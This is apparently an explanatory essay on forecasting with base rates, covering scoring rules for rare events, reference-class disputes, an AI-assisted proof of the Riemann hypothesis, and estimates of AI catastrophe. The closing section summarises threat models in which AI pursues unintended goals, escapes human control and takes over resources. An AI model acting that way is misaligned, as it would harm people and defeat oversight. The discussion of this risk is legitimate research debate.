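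Other results from 2026 suggest that combining a language model's forecasts with statistical ones improves accuracy. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), adding a language model to a calibrated statistical forecast lowered the Brier score from 0.1737 to 0.1691. In a separate comparison, some models were given an outside probability before making their own forecasts. Their scores improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but their forecasts mostly repeated that probability, so combining the two helped only about half as much. A forecaster who starts from a base rate may therefore be more accurate alone but add less to an average that already includes that base rate.

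Developers now routinely give instructions like these. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, prompts a forecasting agent to settle on the outside view before considering the details. But the agent still has to choose a reference class. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) found that agents could use the same method to calculate a starting probability but apply it to different data. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence for such agents mixed and recommends testing them against simple alternatives.

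### Questions that nobody has scored

Almost all of this evidence concerns frequent events and questions that can be settled soon. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the organisers of the IARPA tournaments picked questions whose answers they thought had a probability between 10% and 90%. They learn little about forecasters' skill from a question that everyone gets right, such as whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow.

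Long-term forecasts are a partial exception. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2016) examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

### How many forecasts would it take?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scores can barely detect one kind of error in forecasts of rare events. Their essay is mainly about forecasts of human extinction, but the argument applies to other rare events too.

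Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, predict a huge number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a probability of one in a million. How many forecasts would we need to be 95% sure that F would score better?

Under the Brier score, suppose the true probability is p and the forecast is q. Counting one answer, the expected score is:

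p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for forecasting the wrong probability. It is zero only if q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

If G says 1% for an event that is practically impossible, the penalty is only 0.01², or 0.0001. Only 1% of the events have a true probability below 1%, so the average penalty over all events is about 0.0000003. Luck moves the score of a single forecast by roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that we would need about a trillion forecasts from each person to detect such a small difference.

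The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it punishes confident mistakes more. With natural logarithms, if an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the score is −4.6. After a forecast of one in a million it is −13.8, and after a forecast of zero it is minus infinity, which no later success can make up for. The expected difference between F and G is about 75 times as large as under the Brier score, and the number of forecasts falls to about a hundred million. (Both figures are rough. Including the constant factors that the essay leaves out gives about 2 trillion and 2 billion.)

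These numbers are so large because we assumed that F and G forecast *different* events. If they answer the same questions, chance affects both scores almost equally, and nearly all of its effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and only the roughly 1,000 with true probabilities below 1% would affect the difference. We could also check how often events happened when G said 1%, without using the scores. If none of about 300 such events happened, that would be evidence, by the rule of three, that 1% was too high.

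We can detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events if we have many such forecasts to check. This is very hard with an ordinary tournament record, which contains a few hundred questions and hardly any with probabilities below 1%. Checking a forecast of one in a million would take about 3 million similar cases. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, we would also have to assume that the forecaster's skill with other rare events carries over.

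The logarithmic score is a proper score, so it rewards unsure forecasters for reporting the *average* of their range, as a footnote to the essay explains. Someone who thinks that 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right should say 0.5%, which is close to the high end but is still what the person believes on average. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go slightly too far when they add that the score gives these forecasters a reason to report the high end itself because guessing too low can be penalized so heavily.

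### Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, objects that even a perfect probability may be the wrong thing to forecast. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that when the size of an event matters, being good at yes-or-no forecasts does not lead to good results and can accompany bad ones.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put this mathematically. Let X be the harm an event does and K some threshold. A yes-or-no question asks for P(X > K), the chance of crossing the threshold. A decision depends on the expected harm from events beyond it:

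expected harm = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(x) dx

Here P(x) is the chance that the harm exceeds x, and the integral runs from K upwards. The first term is what the expected harm from events over the threshold would be if each caused harm of exactly K. The second term adds the expected harm beyond K, which can be far larger than the first term when the tail is fat.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war next year that kills more than a million people. Under a power law with exponent α, the chance of exceeding any higher number falls in proportion to that number raised to the power −α. The figures below limit deaths to 8 billion:

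| How deaths are distributed above 1 million | Chance of more than 100 million deaths | Expected deaths from such wars |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly at the threshold | 0 | 10,000 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 1 in 100 million | 15,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 million |

A 1% forecast is equally right in every row, but the expected number of deaths varies by a factor of almost 180. Taleb and colleagues estimate that the exponent for pandemics and wars is below 1, which would make the expected harm infinite if nothing limited it. They conclude that governments should study the shape of the whole distribution instead of relying on top forecasters for a single number.

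Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, had answered an earlier version of this criticism. Tetlock and colleagues say they set out to help intelligence analysts with short-term questions, not to measure the tails of distributions. On more than 400 such questions, their methods produced Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of several rivals, including a prediction market for analysts with access to secret information.

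Tetlock and colleagues also argue that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. Someone can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle accelerators, and a government can't prepare for every imagined disaster. Taleb accepts that some warnings are frivolous. They see deciding which ones to ignore as a probability judgement, even if nobody writes down a number.

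The two sides also use examples with very different changes in probability. Taleb and colleagues ask what anyone would do differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. If the distribution of deaths above the threshold stays the same, the first change raises the expected harm by 13% and the second multiplies it by ten, whatever the distribution's exponent. A yes-or-no forecast is therefore useful in Taleb's terms, but only when combined with an estimate of how bad the event would be.

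It is less clear whether anyone can make such forecasts well for very rare events. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. When they wrote, nobody had tested how quickly the benefit falls.

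## How do forecasters decide how far to trust a base rate?

Experienced forecasters tend to start from a base rate and decide how much to adjust it. Nobody has scored enough forecasts of rare events to show how much adjustment is best, so forecasters rely on a practical routine. They define the outcome, list several reference classes, compare the rates, ask whether the causes of past outcomes still operate, adjust the estimate, and write down what would change it.

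### Defining the outcome

One exercise in *Base Rates and Reference Classes* is to estimate the chance of a military conflict between France and the United States in the next year. The two countries fought an undeclared naval war, the Quasi-War, from 1798 to 1800. If that was their last conflict, 221 years had passed without one by late 2021, when the chapter was written, and Laplace's rule gives 1/223, or 0.4%. But American troops who landed in North Africa in November 1942 fought soldiers of the Vichy government, which was collaborating with Germany. If that counts, the gap is only 79 years and the estimate is 1/81, or 1.2%.

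Two forecasters could agree on the facts of every battle and still get base rates that differ by a factor of three, because they define the event differently. Forecasters try to settle the definition before they count anything, because someone who does it afterwards can easily choose the one that gives the answer they expected.

### Listing classes before looking up their rates

The same danger applies to reference classes. The chapter describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 presidential election. The article put him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, and his strong polls raised the forecast to 3%. Any candidate who won would not have belonged to the class, so the base rate had to be 0% and added nothing to the opinion that Trump could not win.

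The chapter recommends using the simplest reference classes available, or averaging over many so that no single choice dominates. Listing the classes before looking up their rates also makes it harder to drop one because its rate is inconvenient.

In January 2015 Greek voters elected a left-wing government that rejected the terms of the country's rescue loans, and many commentators thought Greece might leave the euro. No country had ever done so. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a Greek exit while discussing events with no reference class, for which they suggest that people state their beliefs as probabilities and use Bayesian methods. But Tetlock has also used the Greek standoff to teach that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that good forecasters find comparison classes even for events that look unique. Greece belonged to at least three:

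| Class | Record up to the end of 2014 | Chance of leaving within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All members of the eurozone | No departures in 223 member-years | 0.4% |
| Members living on rescue loans | No departures in about 17 member-years | 5% |
| Countries sharing a currency after their common state broke up | Czechs and Slovaks split their currency within six weeks, and most former Soviet republics left the rouble within about two years | Perhaps 70% |

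The first two estimates come from Laplace's rule and the third is a rough guess. A simple average of all three is 25%, which comes almost entirely from the third class. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives about 8%, so a forecaster who wants to average the estimates still has to choose a method.

Thinking about causes helps more. The Czechoslovak and Soviet currencies broke up because new governments wanted their own, whereas most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so the third class deserves little weight. The first class is a poor fit because it treats Greece as no more likely to leave than Germany. The second is better, but its record covers only 17 years, so much of its 5% estimate comes from Laplace's uniform prior. Partial pooling would move that estimate toward the 0.4% for all members. Any estimate from 1% to 10% would have been reasonable. Greece accepted a new loan agreement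 that summer and kept the euro.

### Signs that a base rate is weak

When plausible reference classes give base rates that differ by a factor of more than 100, as they do for Greece, past frequencies are a weak guide, however forecasters average them. A base rate is also less reliable if it drifts over time. In the Metaculus guide, the forecaster Ryan Beck gives the example of predicting American inflation early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, or about 20%, but in none of the last 30.

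If those years were exchangeable, the chance that all 15 would fall in the first 43 would be about 1 in 10,000. The rate had clearly changed, so the 20% averaged at least two different periods. The more recent record seemed a better guide, but it included no global pandemic. Inflation reached about 8% in 2022, and Beck admits staying too close to the base rate and missing the rise.

Beck mainly asks whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. If the answer is unclear, he advises keeping the base rate, because it includes the effects of causes the forecaster has not thought of. He also distinguishes between kinds of base rate. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having it. A missile test is a political decision rather than a random draw, so if North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of the past 50 years, 5% would be only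 a sensible starting point for next year's forecast.

A base rate is also weak if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky compares using a good reference class to drawing another ball from a barrel after earlier draws have revealed a lot about its contents. In one experiment he cites, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Each year's shopping is much like the previous year's, so the previous year's finishing date is a good forecast.

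Share prices can quickly move outside their past range. In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim, a superforecaster (one of the top performers in the Good Judgment Project), discusses Tesla. Its share price had been between $200 and $1,000 for about 90% of the previous year, but was $1,800 when he wrote. Few other companies had grown ninefold in a year, and those that had were nothing like Tesla. Manheim instead used the prices of options, which are contracts that pay out if a share moves far enough. Forecasters can infer from these prices how large a move traders expect. He says this method easily beat the statistical models that some other superforecasters built for questions about asset prices.

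A known new cause can make even a good base rate irrelevant. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser gives the example of a visitor to San Francisco who picks a Thai restaurant based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. On the way, someone offers the visitor a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The reviews and opinions were based on meals eaten without the fruit, so the forecast of an enjoyable dinner no longer holds.

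### Adjusting the estimate

A forecaster who changes a base rate should be able to say how strong the evidence for the change is. Manheim's readers discussed whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from a 0.3% chance of death, based on the death rate for American women of 58, and thought raising it to 10% was implausible. That change requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37. Another forecaster replied that the death rate mostly reflects natural causes, which were not the main risk for Maxwell. If so, it makes more sense to estimate the other risks separately than to scale up the 0.3%.

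*Base Rates and Reference Classes* uses this approach to estimate the chance that Joe Biden would finish his term. It lowers the actuarial tables' 15% risk of death to 10.5%, because rich people live longer, then adds 3.5% for assassination and about 2% for resignation, removal or the end of the presidency. That leaves an 84% chance. Each extra step required another judgement, and the result was within eight percentage points of all the simpler estimates.

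More detail can also make a forecaster too confident. Manheim describes people who forecast deaths from COVID-19 with a simple trend and allowed for large errors because they knew it was crude. Some then switched to an epidemic model and ran it 100 times with different infection rates. The results fell in a narrow range, which they trusted because the model seemed to cover the obvious uncertainties. But the model's assumptions stopped holding when schools reopened or people became more careful.

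After the initial estimate, most changes should be small. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock gives the example of a candidate whose estimated chance of winning moves from 60% to 58%, 57% and then 63% as ordinary news arrives, though good forecasters update quickly after big events. Forecasters should also account for the passage of time. If an event has a 5% chance of happening within five years at a constant hazard rate, and a year passes without it, the forecast for the remaining four years should be about 4%.

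Some checks don't require any observed outcomes. Tetlock suggests asking someone for the chance of an accident in the next week and then in the next year. If both answers are the same, at least one is probably wrong. He also recommends looking for early warning signs and revising the list of signs every year.

Writing down the forecast and its reasons protects against hindsight. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers. On average they remembered figures 31 percentage points too high, according to an extract from his book in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%.

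### Reference class tennis

People who disagree about a forecast often propose opposing reference classes, and each insists that theirs is the right one. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". His example is a dispute about whether AI systems that improve themselves would transform the world:

- One writer put this idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true.
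- The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. He extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two.
- Yudkowsky said that, if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which very little continued as before.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people use the phrase "outside view" to end the discussion. He argues that the experiments on homework and shopping don't show that one should ignore the details of an unprecedented event, and that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their reference class. He would rather list the past events without labels and ask how much they reveal about the new one. If they reveal little, he prefers rough conclusions about causes, such as that a change will be large, without a date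 or growth rate.

Hanson objected that he had spent much time on arguments about causes and had never tried to stop anyone from making them. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he defends the outside view by arguing that new theories are too easy to invent. When people test a concept on familiar problems, they soon find out if it fails. They can't do this for distant or unfamiliar problems, so he thinks they should rely on concepts that researchers have already found useful elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument against trusting a clever new story. It is weaker support for a class of four growth spurts spread over 600 million years, since a concept such as "economic growth" may work well for modern economies without applying to animal brains.

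Stuart Armstrong argues in *The Outside View isn't magic* that a good model of the cause settles arguments about which reference class a case belongs to. Schools rewarded for better test scores, for example, often find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Once people understand that such schemes fail when those who gain from a measure can also manipulate it, they only have to check whether that is true of a new scheme, rather than argue about whether it belongs with earlier failures. A shoe factory, for instance, has little reason to falsify its sales to influence interest rates, because its sales are such a tiny part of the economy.

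Armstrong still thinks past cases are useful for exposing human biases, such as optimism about deadlines. His argument is strongest when people have tested the model, which they often haven't done for rare events. NASA's managers had a model of the shuttle too, but the record of booster failures was a better guide to the risk of an accident.

It can be hard to tell even afterwards which approach worked. Muehlhauser cites computer chips as a success for reasoning about causes. The speed of a single processor had grown for decades, but engineers who understood heat and power could see that the growth would stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004. A researcher who later checked the industry's technical forecasts for Muehlhauser found warnings of a possible barrier at about the right time. But he found nobody who had predicted that progress *would* stop, and the industry's speed targets remained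 far too high for several more years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting and AI, wants people to drop the term "outside view". He noticed that they used it for counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and feeling that an idea sounded strange. People then trusted all of these methods because of evidence that supports only the first. He would prefer people to name the method they are using. Yudkowsky worried that they would just start calling any comparison a reference class. Kokotajlo thought that would still be an improvement, because others could then ask which class and why. Tetlock says in *Interview with Prof Tetlock on epistemic modesty, predicting catastrophic risks* that the line between the inside and outside views is blurry on close inspection.

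Muehlhauser's milder proposal is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", combine several reference classes according to how relevant they seem, and then adjust the resulting estimate. Manheim agrees that forecasters should consult several models, but he thinks that each reference class already depends on a model. For example, to estimate how long Kim Jong-un will live, a demographer looks at North Korean men, while a political scientist looks at dictators.

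Combining classes protects against one very badly chosen class, as in the Trump forecast. It doesn't show how much weight each class should get. One of Manheim's readers offered $100 to anyone who could solve that problem. Combining classes also fails if they all omit the same cause.

### Would a famous conjecture be settled within five years?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people suspect is true but have not proved. Suppose that in mid-2024 a forecaster wanted to know whether a famous conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would be settled by mid-2029. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, and there was a $1 million prize for proving it, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

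"Settled" should include disproofs as well as proofs, and the forecaster has to name the conjecture in advance. If each of 129 conjectures has a 3% chance of being settled and the chances are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be. Someone who waits to see which one is settled and then calls it a surprise has confused the chance that a particular conjecture will be settled with the chance that any of them will.

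Several researchers had already collected data on how long conjectures stay open. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) used 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them settled, and found that a constant rate of 1% a year fitted about as well as anything else. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a similar list, updated in 2020, and estimated that half of all notable conjectures remain open after 117 years. The forecaster could also use the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2024 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

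Lists of solved problems give a misleading estimate of how long problems take to solve, because they leave out the problems that are still unsolved. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of conjectures, the first four of which took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years to prove, or 42.5 on average. That average doesn't account for conjectures that are still unproved.

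| Class | Yearly rate | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette's list | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| Bergal's list | 1 in 169 | 3% |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 to 2024 | 1 in 147 | 3% |
| Four solved conjectures from Kang and colleagues | 1 in 42.5 | 11% |

Hisano and Sornette made the same mistake in an earlier forecast about P versus NP, the still-unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate, based on 18 solved problems, of a 50% chance that someone would settle the question by 2024. In 2012 Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%. They don't show the calculation, but a rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem became famous, to 2024. The first 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, and the same rate over the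 remaining 12 gives only 11%.

Without the last row, the classes agree on 3% to 5%. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two lists overlap, both probably leave out many minor, quickly solved conjectures, and all the classes record the work of human mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette warned that the growing number of mathematicians made it hard to draw firm conclusions. Many excellent mathematicians had also failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, so it was probably harder than average, which would justify a figure nearer 2%.

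The forecaster then had to ask whether a new cause might appear. Google DeepMind had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018, and in July 2024 its systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was impressive, but a long way from research. The possibility still deserved some weight. Let w be the chance that AI would soon become very good at research mathematics, and q the chance that it would then settle this conjecture in time:

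P = (1 − w) × 3% + w × q

The result is about 4% if w is 5% and q is 20%, and 12% if w is 20% and q is 50%. Both estimates were defensible in 2024. A careful forecaster would also have noted what evidence should raise w, such as an AI system solving problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

These signs soon appeared. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025. In First Proof, a later test of research-level mathematics, AI models solved over half the problems, with varying degrees of human help. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems.

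On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted it, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

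It is hard to fault forecasters for not foreseeing this in 2024, because even people who followed the field closely were still not expecting it well after that. In October 2025 a small prediction market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, put the chance that AI would solve *any* conjecture on its list before 2027 at about 18%. In August 2026, about three months before the proof, Claude improved a lower bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

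The proof is therefore only modest evidence about who forecast well in 2024. It favours a 12% forecast over a 3% forecast by 4 to 1. The fair criticism of a flat 3% is that it left out the possibility of a new kind of mathematician, which people were already trying to build.

By the end of 2026, the old rate clearly no longer applied. Two of the six open Millennium problems had been settled that year, and at the old rate of 1 in 147 a year for each problem, the chance of settling two or more in a single year is about 1 in 1,500. But a new rate is hard to estimate. A rate based only on 2026, with two solutions in about 5.3 problem-years, would give P versus NP an 85% chance of being settled within five years, compared with 3% at the old rate. The 85% is probably too high, because the forecaster chose the starting date after seeing the results and the two solved problems may have been easier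 for AI. With estimates this far apart, it would be more useful to ask mathematicians whether the methods that solved the other two problems could work on P versus NP.

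## What do base rates say about catastrophe from AI?

No AI system has killed a large share of humanity, so the raw base rate for such a catastrophe is zero. Yet estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen, 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 95% or more from Yudkowsky.

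People with high estimates mostly argue from a mechanism. Companies may build AI that is more capable than any person, it may pursue goals that nobody intended, and people may be unable to stop it. People with low estimates more often point to the historical record, such as the many technologies that frightened people but did not end the world.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for base rates to use as a starting point. The resulting estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which reference classes one uses and how one combines them. The underlying figures cover fifty years and assume that such AI arrives, so someone who doubts that it will arrive soon should lower them.

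One reference class consists of species that became much more intelligent than those around them. About half of all species of large land animals died out after humans reached them, between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. If AI affects humans as humans affected those animals, the chance of human extinction is about 50%. But other great apes are also more intelligent than most animals, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinction that any of them caused. Averaging over the eight species of great ape, including humans, lowers the estimate to 6%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. Counting great apes by genus instead of species gives 17%, because 67% of the genera of large animals died out and there are only four genera of great ape.

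All these figures come from the same wave of extinctions, and they differ only in which animals the extinctions are averaged over. Someone who expects AI to outclass people as thoroughly as people outclass gorillas has no reason to include gorillas in the average. Someone who doubts this can cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's example, quoted by Freitas-Groff, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

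How fast AI changes the world matters just as much. The extinctions took thousands of years, so if AI changes the world no faster than early humans did, the risk within fifty years is close to zero. Freitas-Groff also tries measuring time by the amount of computation that brains or machines perform. On that measure, fifty years is long enough for the whole process.

Another class is inventions that could reasonably have made people fear a disaster on the scale of extinction. None of them caused one, so Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys's rule. One way of counting gives about 81 inventions and a 0.6% chance that the next one causes extinction. Grouping similar inventions leaves about 9 categories and raises the chance to 5%.

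As with the warehouse, the result depends heavily on the prior, and the other rules give very different answers from the same counts:

| Rule | 9 categories | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Haldane, even prior | 0.8% | 0.015% |

The highest figure is over 600 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff expects the estimates from Jeffreys's rule to be too high, because they leave out everything else we know, including how long humanity has survived.

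The lowest estimates come from known extinction risks, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff includes only threats for which someone has estimated the risk from data. On average, each has about a 0.005% chance of ending humanity in fifty years. The highest figure, 0.056%, is for bioterrorism, and it depends on the assumption that deaths from attacks follow a power law up to 8 billion.

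Applying this average to AI assumes that AI is a typical member of the class of things that people say could end humanity. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is very hard and, unlike an asteroid, an AI system might have a goal and work around obstacles to it. This adjustment is reasonable, but it is based on an argument about how AI could cause extinction, and its size does not come from the reference class.

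| Class | Range over fifty years | Weighted average | What the figure depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | 0% to 67% | 6.7% | Which species count, and how fast AI acts |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | The prior, and how one counts inventions |
| Known extinction risks | 0% to 0.056% | 0.005% | Whether AI resembles asteroids and disease |

Averaging over the classes doesn't settle the matter. Freitas-Groff's ordinary average is about 4%, while the geometric average, which gives tiny figures much more influence, is about 0.03%. (Both also include two classes that Freitas-Groff finds less informative, product defects and accidents with existing AI systems.)

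The same survey gives a 5% to 60% chance, or share, for AI taking control of the resources that people now control. The range depends on what counts as control. Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated animals make up only 0.016% of all living matter by weight.

Freitas-Groff offers these numbers as a starting point for discussion. Forecasters can use them to see what they would have to believe to reach a given estimate. For example, a forecaster can get well above 10% from these classes only by relying on what humans did to other animals and treating humans as the relevant species.

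### Are such numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think not. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on the number without asking where it came from. A forecaster could answer by pointing to similar cases, a theory or a good track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor find that none of these is available for extinction from AI:

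- *Similar cases.* Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal nothing about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.
- *Theory.* Physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That is a much weaker assumption, and it has no bearing on loss of control.
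- *Track record.* Someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scores barely penalise people who overestimate very rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. A few elections would reveal the bias of a forecaster who always favoured the party in power, but no comparable test exists for these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. That principle is about how governments should act, and it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high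 one.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities more broadly. Hickman argues that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is already forecasting, and that people understand such words very differently. Numbers also make it easier to see how new evidence should change people's minds. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the American power grid for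 a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, now puts the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000, while the worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, which Hickman doesn't mention. If there is a 1% chance of such an attack, and the risk after one would be 1 in 1,000, then the risk today is at least 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the sceptic's stated figure. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

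Hickman also argues that giving numbers makes forecasters accountable. In the winter of 2021–22, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a useful forecast of an unusual event, and it could be scored within ten weeks, but nobody will be able to score a forecast of human extinction that comes true. Hickman suggests checking instead who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run, which helps only if skill at predicting AI progress carries over to predicting its dangers.

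Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a further difficulty in using these estimates for policy. Astronomers can state the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want that, so it is unclear what "if nobody does anything" would mean. Two people may both estimate the risk at 10%, one assuming strict regulation and the other assuming none. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which can't be worked out from a single figure.

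Harford (2026) makes a similar point in *The problem with P(doom)* with an older example. A mainframe computer company carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast could have been of little use, because the planners hadn't considered that people might want that power in laptops and game consoles.

### The argument from failed predictions

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier warnings came to nothing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander, writing on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has trouble seeing how this comparison could be evidence. One false alarm shows that people sometimes worry needlessly, which is already well known.

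Alexander finds the same weakness in an argument made by people who worry about AI. They point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen, which shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. The coffee story likewise shows that experts can be wrong when they predict danger, but neither story shows how often experts make such mistakes.

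How much an example tells us depends heavily on how someone found it. Suppose we are comparing the hypothesis that 10% of serious warnings come true with the hypothesis that 90% do. If we draw one past warning at random and it turns out to be a false alarm, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. But suppose a speaker searches through 20 past warnings for a false alarm to cite. The search is almost certain to succeed if 10% of warnings come true, and has an 88% chance of succeeding even if 90% do, so the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

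A fair count would also include dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. Alexander doubts that anyone has made such a count or could make one.

Counting failed warnings would be hard partly because people disagree about which ones failed. The blogger algon33 argues that the "doomers" in the usual examples were largely right. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Some rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people who met in them helped organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Algon33 admits that these changes were less harmful than people feared and that their benefits outweighed the harm. So the warning that coffee houses would help people plot against the king came true, but the warning that they would destroy society did not. A count that used the vaguer version of each warning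 could make almost anyone's predictions look accurate.

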